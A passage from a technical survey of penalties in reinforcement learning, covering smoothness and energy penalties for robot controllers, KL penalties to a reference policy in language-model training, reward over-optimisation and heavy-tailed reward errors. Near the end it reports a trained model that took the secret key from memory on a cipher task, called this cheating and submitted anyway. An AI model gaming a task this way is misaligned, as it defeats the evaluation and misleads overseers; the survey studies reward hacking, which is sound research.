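| First difference | 990 / 2.81 | 1,711 / 2.57 | −4 / 0.144 | 102 / 2.22 |
| Second difference | 937 / 1.73 | 1,577 / 2.83 | −5 / 0.143 | 185 / 1.50 |
| Third difference | 725 / 1.44 | 1,379 / 1.82 | −5 / 0.097 | 230 / 1.05 |

Ahmed and colleagues recommend the third-difference penalty, which gave the smoothest actions on every task. But it reduced the return by about 30% on HalfCheetah and Hopper, although returns on Hopper varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the first-difference penalty reduced roughness by 59% and the return by only 6%.

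The comparison favours the third-order penalty in two ways. It measures smoothness by the same quantity that this penalty targets, and using an equal λ does not make the penalties equally strong. When an action alternates between two values at every step, the third-order penalty is 16 times the first-order one. A larger λ on the first-order penalty might have closed much of the gap.

Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, found little benefit from penalising large or abrupt commands. Their simulated robot arm overshot its targets and oscillated around them, so they added two penalties to the policy's training loss, one on the size of commands and one on the change between consecutive commands. They tried every combination of the coefficients 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The arm moved more slowly and its commands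 looked smoother, but some oscillation remained. Learning was also slower, and the arm spent the most time on target with neither penalty.

Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy in this experiment learned from errors passed back through a second network that predicted the arm's motion. That network's predictions got worse as the penalties grew, though the penalties did not apply to it. Huebotter and colleagues suspect that slower movements gave it less varied data. The result still shows that shaking can have causes that a smoothness penalty doesn't remove. The experiment did not measure wear or energy use, so it cannot show whether the smoother commands would have helped a real arm.

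Energy penalties involve a similar trade-off. Aractingi and colleagues measured it by training policies with different weights on the power penalty and commanding each policy to run at 1.5 metres per second for five seconds in simulation.

| Weight on power | Average power | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s |
| 1 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s |
| 2 | 12.0 W | 0.121 m/s |
| 3 | 11.0 W | 0.141 m/s |
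| 4 | 10.2 W | 0.145 m/s |
| 10 | 7.7 W | 0.198 m/s |

Raising the weight on the power penalty from 0 to 1 saved 4 watts and added 0.013 metres per second of error. Raising it from 1 to 4 saved another 3.5 watts but added four times as much error. A policy trained with separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration used 15.5 watts and had an error of 0.122 metres per second. The power penalty with a weight of 2 matched that error using 23% less power, and it required tuning one weight instead of three.

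### Noise and delay

A smoother policy might earn less reward in a perfect simulator and still do better when sensors are noisy or slow. Mysore and colleagues added the spatial term to CAPS partly to provide this robustness, because the temporal term constrains the policy only along the path the robot takes. Ahn and colleagues show that the temporal term alone provides some of this robustness.

Penalising changes between successive commands also pulls together a policy's commands in different states that lead to the same next state. Suppose two equally common states lead to a state where the command is 0.5, and the commands in the two earlier states are 0.4 and 0.6. The average squared change over time is 0.01. If two of the earlier states are drawn independently at random, the average squared difference between their commands is 0.02. Ahn and colleagues prove that this difference is never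 more than twice the average squared change over time. The penalty therefore helps against sensor noise if similar states tend to lead to the same next states, which is plausible for smooth physical systems but not guaranteed.

Their method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and gradually increases its weight during training. Across five simulated tasks and two training algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), it reduced a measure of high-frequency movement by 63.2% on average. The researchers then added random errors to the sensor readings of the trained policies. The table shows average returns over ten training runs, with clean readings and with errors of up to half of each reading's usual standard deviation.

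| Task | No penalty, clean | No penalty, noisy | CATS, clean | CATS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 | 1,343 | 3,002 | 1,743 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 | 1,114 | 3,046 | 1,846 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 | 1,652 | 4,071 | 2,427 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 | 2,902 | 4,714 | 3,583 |

Noise reduced the return of the CATS policies by 24% to 42%, compared with 31% to 58% for the unpenalised policies. However, on Walker with PPO, CAPS had a higher return than CATS at a moderate noise level (3,831 against 3,588).

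The methods described so far do not remove one cause of shaking. When a policy is trained to choose actions that a value network (the critic) rates highly, the critic's estimates can have several peaks across the possible actions. A small change in state can then make a different peak the highest, so the preferred action jumps. *POISE* (2026) applies its penalty to the critic and leaves the policy's training objective unchanged.

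With a single motor, the critic's estimate for a command a near a peak has roughly the form −(b/2)(a − m)², where m is the preferred command and b measures how sharply the peak curves. Suppose the slope of the estimate at the old command changes by u when the robot moves to the next state. The preferred command then shifts by u/b, and keeping the old command would lose u²/(2b) of estimated value. If u = 1, a sharp peak with b = 10 shifts by 0.1 and the loss is 0.05, while a flat peak with b = 1 shifts by 1 and the loss is 0.5. *POISE* penalises u²/b, so the same change in slope incurs a larger penalty where the peak is flat. An earlier method, PAVE, penalised the slope change and the curvature separately.

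The penalty reduced high-frequency movement by an average factor of 5.9 on six simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm that follows its critic closely, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. Return fell by 11% on Hopper, rose by 14% on Ant and showed no clear change on the other four tasks. However, the researchers had used the test runs to choose the penalty's weight for each task. When they used one weight for all tasks, chosen on separate runs, the penalty smoothed movement about as much, but return on Hopper was 26% lower than without the penalty.

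The most striking results in *POISE* came from slowing the controller so that each command lasted four steps. Its policies then lost 42% of their return on Hopper and 34% on Walker, while every rival method lost at least 81%. When sensor readings arrived one step late, the return barely changed on Hopper and fell by 24% on Walker, where the rivals lost between 11% and 43%. Delay was one of the errors in Tan and colleagues' simulator, so these tests are relevant to real robots, but *POISE* did not test its policies on any.

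### Gains on real hardware

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a quadrotor drone. An earlier controller, trained with carefully tuned rewards, tracked a pilot's commands fairly well in simulation, but its rapid switching could overheat the real motors. Only a handful of training runs produced a controller that could fly the drone safely. With CAPS and a simpler reward, training consistently produced controllers fit to fly, and power consumption fell by almost 80%. The CAPS penalty probably accounts for much of the improvement, because the simpler reward alone had previously failed to produce safe controllers.

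Ahn and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on a real Franka arm, with no smoothness penalties in the reward. The arm had to reach a target and stay within a set distance of it for one second. In simulation, plain PPO stayed within 10 centimetres every time. On the real arm, it succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets because the arm shook too much to hold its position, while CAPS succeeded on 18 and CATS on 26. In a second task, the arm had to place a cube but did not have to hold still afterwards. Plain PPO scored 4 out of 10, CAPS 6 and CATS 5.

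Smoother motion did not fully close the gap between simulation and reality. With a stricter limit of 5 centimetres, CATS succeeded on every target in simulation but on only 6 of 36 in reality. CAPS moved the real arm slightly more smoothly than CATS but reached no targets. The researchers tested one trained policy per method on each task, so part of the difference could be luck in training.

Many other successful transfers are weaker evidence, because they combine several remedies. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 with 14 penalty terms, including ones for changes in action, torque and joint acceleration. The policy worked on the real robot without further training and recovered from three kicks. But the researchers had also varied the simulated robot's mass and friction, and replaced the simulator's motor model with a network trained on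 data from the real motors. Transfer had been difficult before they added that network. Aractingi and colleagues' policies also worked on the real Solo12 at the first attempt, on grass, pebbles and slopes, but the power figures in their table come from simulation.

### When the trade is worth making

A fall in simulated return doesn't reliably show how much a penalty hurts performance on the real robot, which may never have been able to achieve some of that return. *No Eyes, No Problem* reports an example that used random limits on how fast the joints could respond during training, rather than a penalty. The limits made the simulated hand much slower, but the real hand completed more rotations than before. It still dropped the balls in every trial.

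These penalties hurt performance when the task needs sudden movements that the robot can make safely. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-kilogram humanoid to imitate recordings of human motion. The policy kept failing at some feasible movements, such as rapid changes of direction, even when it practised only the ones it had failed. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward's penalties on effort and abruptness, which suppress forceful movements whether or not the hardware can handle them. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein (2026) similarly argues that imposing too many real-world constraints during training leads to poor exploration.

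Jiang and colleagues' solution is to treat penalties that protect the robot separately from those that encourage gentle movement. For a specialist policy trained on the difficult motions, they kept the reward penalties for exceeding limits on torque, joint speed and joint position, but removed those for effort and abrupt change. They encouraged smoothness through the training loss instead, using CAPS and a successor, Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes. A steady, rapid rise in force then incurs little penalty, while shaking is still penalised heavily. The final controller recovered more of the difficult motions than a strong baseline and tracked new motions more accurately. It also learned from a second specialist, trained for balance with adjusted gravity, so the overall improvement cannot be attributed solely to moving the smoothness penalty.

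## How a KL penalty to a reference policy differs from a penalty on extreme actions

The penalties used on robots depend on a measurable property of the action, such as torque or jerk. Words have no such physical properties, and developers of language models have mostly relied instead on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Both kinds of penalty can keep a policy away from an extreme, but they need different information and fail in different cases.

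### What the KL penalty measures

Let π(a) be the probability of action a under the trained policy and π₀(a) its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference policy tosses a fair coin between two actions and the trained policy always takes the first, the divergence is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. Training subtracts β times this number from the average reward.

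In a language model the action is a whole answer, and there are too many possible answers to calculate the KL divergence exactly. Lambert, in *Regularization*, describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample an answer from the trained model and subtract the reference model's log-probability for that answer from the trained model's. The average over many samples estimates the KL divergence. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so several hundred slightly unusual tokens can add as much to the penalty as a few bizarre ones.

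### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision with rewards r(a), training maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(a) turns the objective into

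β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. For any two actions a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of one action over another by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.25, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by about 55, and with β = 0.1, by about 22,000. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

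### Linear and convex penalties

An expected action cost, Σ π(a)c(a), is linear in the policy's probabilities. Subtracting λ times this cost from the expected reward gives Σ π(a)(r(a) − λc(a)), which is still an expected reward, with r − λc in place of r. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its penalty on the size of control inputs this way, adding it to the reward and analysing the sum as a single cost. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best policy always takes the action with the highest penalised reward, unless several actions tie.

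The KL divergence is convex, so the penalty on a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their separate penalties, and usually less. With the coin-tossing reference, a policy that always takes the first action has a divergence of 0.69, as does one that always takes the second, but a policy that tosses a coin between them has a divergence of zero. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the KL penalty can still be written as part of a reward, r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). But this reward depends on the policy itself and falls as the policy takes the action more often, so the best policy keeps some probability on every action that the reference policy allows. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a similar construction, a linear function plus a strongly convex term, to discourage policies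 that are almost deterministic.

For Korbak and colleagues, the main reason to use a KL penalty on language models is that maximising reward alone would produce a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. That would be a poor language model even if the reward were perfect, since someone who asks for a story twice does not want the same story. A penalty on extreme actions does not solve this problem, because it only changes which text scores highest. Korbak and colleagues compare the reference policy to a prior belief in statistics, which the reward updates as evidence would. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that keeping a mixture of actions also gives some protection against an adversary who alters the rewards.

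### The two penalties on three actions

If the machine in the earlier example of effort and wear can run only at effort 0, 0.5 or 1, the proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the true rewards are 0, 0.25 and 0. The reference policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, the formula gives them weights of 0.50, 0.49 × e⁵ ≈ 72.7 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220.3, so full effort gets 75% of the probability. The table shows the results of other penalties.

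| Policy | Effort 0 | Effort 0.5 | Effort 1 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.12 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% | 0.06 |
| KL, β = 0.25 | 11% | 78% | 12% | 0.19 |
| KL, β = 1 | 37% | 61% | 2% | 0.15 |
| Action penalty a² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Action penalty a² and KL, β = 0.25 | 27% | 72% | 0.5% | 0.18 |

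At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is too weak to offset the extra proxy reward from full effort. A policy that always ran at full effort would have a KL divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Its chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster, would be 99. At β = 1, the policy stays close to the reference, which does nothing half the time. A β near 0.25 works best, but the policy still runs at full effort 12% of the time.

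The action penalty does better because a² is exactly the wear that the proxy reward leaves out. In practice, a penalty would seldom match the missing cost so exactly. With both the action penalty and the KL penalty, the policy chooses full effort only 0.5% of the time, but the true reward is slightly lower than with KL alone because the machine spends more time doing nothing. The combination is more attractive when the extreme action is dangerous. If full effort broke the machine and had a true reward of −5, KL alone at β = 0.25 would average −0.39 and the combination 0.15.

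The KL penalty gives almost no protection when the reference policy itself favours extreme actions. Suppose an earlier round of training left the machine usually running at full effort, so that the reference probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. With β = 0.25, the KL-penalised policy runs at full effort 99% of the time, and no value of β brings that below 90%. With the action penalty alone, the policy still selects 0.5, because that penalty doesn't depend on the reference. With both penalties, the policy runs at full effort 83% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference.

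Designers can use a KL penalty without specifying why an unusual action is bad, as long as they have a reference policy whose behaviour is worth preserving. A penalty on extreme actions doesn't require a reference policy, but someone has to define a measure that gives worse actions higher scores.

### Good and bad changes cost the same

The formula for π* does not include the true reward, so even if full effort caused no wear and really were the best action, the KL penalty with β = 0.25 would still give it a probability of 12%. The penalty a² would also be wrong, since it would still select 0.5. But that penalty is based on the specific belief that effort causes wear, which engineers can test and drop. The KL penalty applies to every change in behaviour, including changes that nobody suspects of doing harm.

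Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive what a KL penalty guarantees when a checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Suppose training starts at the reference policy, where the checker accepts a share p of answers, and follows the exact gradient with penalty coefficient β. The KL divergence then never exceeds (1 − p)/β, and the probability of a wrong answer that passes the checker never moves more than √(KL/2) from its starting value.

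These limits are loose at the penalty strengths that developers use. If p is 0.5, keeping the change below 10 percentage points requires a divergence of at most 0.02, which is guaranteed only if β is at least 25. With β = 0.001, the guaranteed limit on the divergence is 500, which is too large to rule out any change in p. The actual change may be much smaller than the limit allows.

Moya and colleagues also show that no setting of β can guarantee fewer wrong answers without a loss of correct ones. The same answers could pass the checker in two worlds, with the correct answers in one being the wrong answers in the other. The rewards and the reference policy would be the same in both, so training would make the same updates, and any update that reduced wrong answers in one world would reduce correct answers in the other. An action penalty has the same limit unless it reflects real knowledge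 of which answers are bad. An action penalty is meant to supply that knowledge, whereas the KL penalty has no term for it.

A KL penalty can undo an improvement. Suppose a checker accepts both a correct and an incorrect answer, and the policy already gives the correct one a higher probability than the reference does. Because both answers earn the same reward, the best KL-penalised policy is the reference, so training makes the incorrect answer more likely again.

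### Failures that have no size

Some failures are not extreme on any scale that designers would think to measure. For example, a 200-word answer about tax might begin sensibly and then drift into a fluent mixture of legal phrases and fragments of other languages. Its length is normal and it contains no forbidden word. A reward model that was not trained on such text might score it highly.

The reference model, however, would give most of those tokens a tiny probability. If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.00001, that token adds log 50,000, or about 10.8, to the log-ratio. Fifty such tokens add about 540, so at β = 0.01 the penalty subtracts 5.4 points from the reward, even if nobody foresaw this kind of nonsense.

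Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive special characters among the signs that optimisation has gone wrong, which would all usually be improbable under a sound reference model. He also lists mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a very wrong answer. A KL penalty is less likely to help with that, because a plausible mistake can be quite probable under the reference model.

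### Early findings with reward models

The KL penalty became standard in training on human preferences. In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested how well it prevents over-optimisation, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They varied the penalty's coefficient, β, and tracked the gold score, which stood in for the true reward.

The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

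d(A − B log d), where d = √KL,

and A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at log d = A/B − 1 and then falls. Changing β did not move the policy onto a better curve. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same one, so stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have given the same gold score. Engineers call this early stopping.

The penalised policies reached higher proxy scores for a given divergence. The formula for π* would suggest this, since π* earns the most proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

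The same experiments show why KL divergence is a poor measure of the amount of optimisation. Picking the best of n samples gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 for n = 60,000, whereas reinforcement learning diverged much further for a similar proxy score. Gao and colleagues add that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and that a change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without affecting either score.

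*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared a learned reward model with an exact checker on an arithmetic puzzle. With the reward model, the policy improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting performance, as it moved to kinds of answer that the reward model had not seen in training. A strong KL penalty held back learning, and a weak one let performance drop. With the exact checker, the policy kept improving without any KL penalty.

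### KL penalties when the checker is right

Even an exact checker does not rule out over-optimisation, because a policy can get better at its training problems while getting worse at new ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then resumed training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference policy and setting the penalty weight β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

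Without a penalty, accuracy on the competition problems began to fall immediately. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. With β = 1, accuracy held steady, but the model stopped improving. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's influential reasoning model, R1, used β = 0.001. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated quickly.

Part of their explanation is that this form of the KL penalty averages over what the trained policy does, so it adds little for methods that the policy has stopped using. Suppose the reference solves a problem by four methods, each with probability 0.25. Even if training leaves the policy with only one, the divergence rises no higher than log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.01, that reduces the reward by 0.014 points, so a method that succeeds slightly more often on the training problems can easily displace the others, even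 if they work better on new ones.

The KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π), averages over what the reference policy does, so it grows without limit as the policy stops using one of the reference's methods. Huang and colleagues measured both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π₀), which the penalty targets, but had a much weaker effect on KL(π₀‖π). This is consistent with the policy losing some of the reference's methods. At β = 1, the penalty suppressed nearly all change, good or bad.

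Huang and colleagues' own remedy, ARMOR, replaces the penalty with examples. Each group of answers used for training includes one correct answer written by the reference model, which helps the policy keep methods it might otherwise lose. The training objective also treats the policy as a mixture of itself and the reference. Average accuracy across three sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8% after 200 more steps, and from 45.6% to 54.3% with a different 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked and then collapsed when they used only the mixture, while training with only the reference answers was stable but reached a lower peak.

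The gains were smaller with a second training algorithm, at 1.7 points, and performance on general knowledge and science questions fell slightly. ARMOR also takes more computation, because the reference model has to keep generating answers until one is correct.

### Why many reasoning models dropped the KL penalty

By the time of these experiments, many developers of reasoning models had already removed the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), the source of the training algorithm that Huang and colleagues started from, gives an early argument for removing it. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the starting model. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from that starting point, and the penalty hinders this. *DAPO* also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the known correct answer, which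 left fewer errors for a policy to exploit.

Later recipes also dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement", and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the KL coefficient β to 0, in line with other recent work. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

These models show that, at least in practice, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty need not lead to degenerate text, although Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that it does. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, which tends to keep it close to where it started even without a penalty. Lambert cites an experiment on giving directions in which models were tested under changed rules. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training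 on fixed example answers reduced it to 1.3%.

Dropping the KL penalty can still harm performance. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text did better on visual mathematics without the penalty at most stages of training, but its reasoning gradually declined later. With the penalty, the model did consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this difference to forgetting, as the unpenalised model moved further from its starting point. A developer who cares about broad ability as well as mathematics may therefore have reason to keep the penalty.

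Some training runs also collapse without a KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that even a coefficient as small as β = 0.0001 prevented it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, reports the same problem at a larger scale, as removing the penalty made the reward crash in a test on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. Its main recipe used β = 0.0001 in the first stage, replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, and dropped the penalty in the second stage.

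A penalty this small probably does not work by changing which policy is best, since at β = 0.0001 one point of reward outweighs a log-ratio of up to 10,000. It more likely stabilises training. In the *Ring-Zero* test, the first sign of trouble was a growing numerical gap between the program that generated the answers and the program that computed the updates. That gap is a fault in the training system, so preventing it provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward.

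Replacing the reference from time to time also changes what the penalty does. If training reaches the optimal policy, π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, and that policy becomes the new reference, the new optimum is proportional to π₀ exp(2r/β). In theory, this is the same as keeping the old reference and halving β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches in training with a reward model. Reducing β to match this formula worked better than keeping it fixed, but replacing the reference worked better still. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model already scored well, whereas a weaker penalty towards a distant reference does not.

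### What replaces it

Developers now pay more attention to a different kind of drift, which arises because large training runs use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute updates. Rounding differences can make the two assign different probabilities to a token even when they hold the same model, and the generating program may also be using a slightly older version. Updates based on mismatched probabilities can push the policy in the wrong direction, and the errors build up over long tasks. According to Lambert, *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, had instability that grew once tasks ran past 10 turns and was absent below 5.

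The newer methods leave out tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. One of them, IcePop, divides the token's probability in the training program by its probability in the generating program. In *InftyThink+* (2026), IcePop weights the token's update by this ratio if the ratio lies inside a set interval, and otherwise ignores the token. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) tested an interval from 0.5 to 5. In its trillion-parameter training run, IcePop largely stopped the rapid growth in disagreement between the programs.

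*Tmax* uses another method, DPPO, which leaves out a token if its probabilities in the generating and training programs differ by more than 0.1. IcePop uses the ratio of the probabilities instead, so the two methods can leave out different tokens. If a token's probability is 0.001 in the generating program and 0.006 in the training program, the ratio is 6 and IcePop leaves it out, but the difference is only 0.005, so DPPO keeps it. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.65, the ratio is 1.3 and IcePop keeps the token, but the difference is 0.15, so DPPO leaves it out.

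Neither method fully prevents collapse. In *Ring-Zero*, training without any correction collapsed within about 800 steps, and training with IcePop collapsed near step 2,700. A different correction to the probability ratio kept training stable. Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe there but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe used no KL penalty (β = 0).

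These limits apply to the gap between the policy that wrote an answer and the policy that learns from it, but they don't limit the total distance from the starting model, because many small updates can add up to a large change. They therefore offer little protection if the reward is wrong, and training methods without a KL penalty depend more on the quality of their checkers.

*Tmax* reports that an AI judge examined 14,601 draft training tasks and found that 76% had checkers too weak to test the result fully. The same AI model repaired most of the faulty tasks, and the rest were discarded. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the drafts. The trained model still took a shortcut in a later test, where it was supposed to break a cipher by analysing it. It instead imported the secret key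 from the program's memory, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the answer anyway. The benchmark scored that attempt zero.

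## Rare extreme behaviour and penalties stronger than KL

The KL penalty averages over everything a policy does, so an action taken once in a thousand attempts adds little to it, however unusual the action is. If the proxy reward for that action is high enough, the policy can gain a lot of reward from it while the penalty barely increases. A penalty on chi-squared divergence discourages such actions much more strongly, as does a hard limit on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action has become.

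### What a rare action costs

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.000001 under the reference policy and 0.001 under the trained policy. The action is now 1,000 times more likely, and it adds 0.001 × log 1,000, or about 0.0069, to the KL divergence. The other actions have become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.0010. The total is about 0.006 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

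If the proxy reward is 10,000 for this action and zero for every other action, the average proxy reward rises by about 10. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.0006. The penalty would outweigh the gain only if β were above about 1,700. At that value, a one-point advantage in reward would change the odds between two ordinary actions by only 0.06%.

Chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

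The rare action contributes 0.001²/0.000001 = 1 to the sum, and the total chi-squared divergence is about 1, roughly 170 times the KL divergence. A penalty coefficient of about 10 is enough to cancel the gain. If the policy took the action twice as often, the KL divergence would slightly more than double, but the chi-squared divergence would quadruple.

### When the KL penalty gives no protection

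Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when the gain from rare actions can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. This depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the reference policy. A reward U is heavy-tailed if Pr(U > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) × Pr(U > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every a > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

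In each row of the table, the policy produces an outcome worth t points with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 to the average reward. The reference policy produces that outcome with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Payoff t | Policy's probability | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
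| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

The KL divergence is roughly the policy's probability of the outcome times the logarithm of the density ratio. With the heavy tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to log t while the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the divergence goes to zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which offsets the shrinking probability, so the divergence stays roughly constant.

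Kwa and colleagues' first theorem generalises this to any heavy-tailed reward distribution. Some other distribution always has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof raises the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, and then lets t grow. Another theorem extends the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the constant Z in the formula for the KL-optimal policy is also infinite, so no best policy exists for any β. For light-tailed rewards, however, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

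The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V is light-tailed but X makes U heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence get arbitrarily high proxy reward. Their true reward is hardly better than the reference policy's, because a light-tailed V can change very little when the divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result holds however V and X are related.

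Their reassuring result does need such an assumption. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This generalises Gao and colleagues' calculation with normally distributed noise, in which the true reward kept rising with the proxy.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it is not enough to assume only that the noise is light-tailed and unbiased at every value of the true reward V. In one counterexample, V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals V when V is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A very high proxy score then nearly always comes from a mediocre output with large positive noise, because true rewards that high are much rarer. As one selects for higher proxy scores,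 the average true reward goes to zero.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed, so they suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. They add that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

The theorems show that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the policy samples, and the policy rarely samples an action with a probability of one in a million. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both become very large, in which case the true reward might grow too.

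They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. In their argument, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Once the exploits earn most of the reward, using divergence on more severe exploits raises the reward more than using it to improve ordinary answers, so the quality of those answers suffers. The argument is informal, and they do not test it in training.

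### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

A language model with a limited answer length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards always have a maximum. In practice, it matters whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model.

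The smaller model's scores for random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify, but Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because they are closer to what a real reference policy would generate.

Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also used a search method that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the Llama model's answers. The Llama model would write that text with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used the text 1% of the time would therefore gain

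0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026

points of reward, at a KL divergence of about

0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats.

That is a very poor trade, because a policy could use the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence to restrict itself to the best one in 630,000 of the Llama model's ordinary answers. Exploiting this text would be catastrophic only if the text scored far higher or were far easier to write.

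Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are consistent with light-tailed error. But their search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it.

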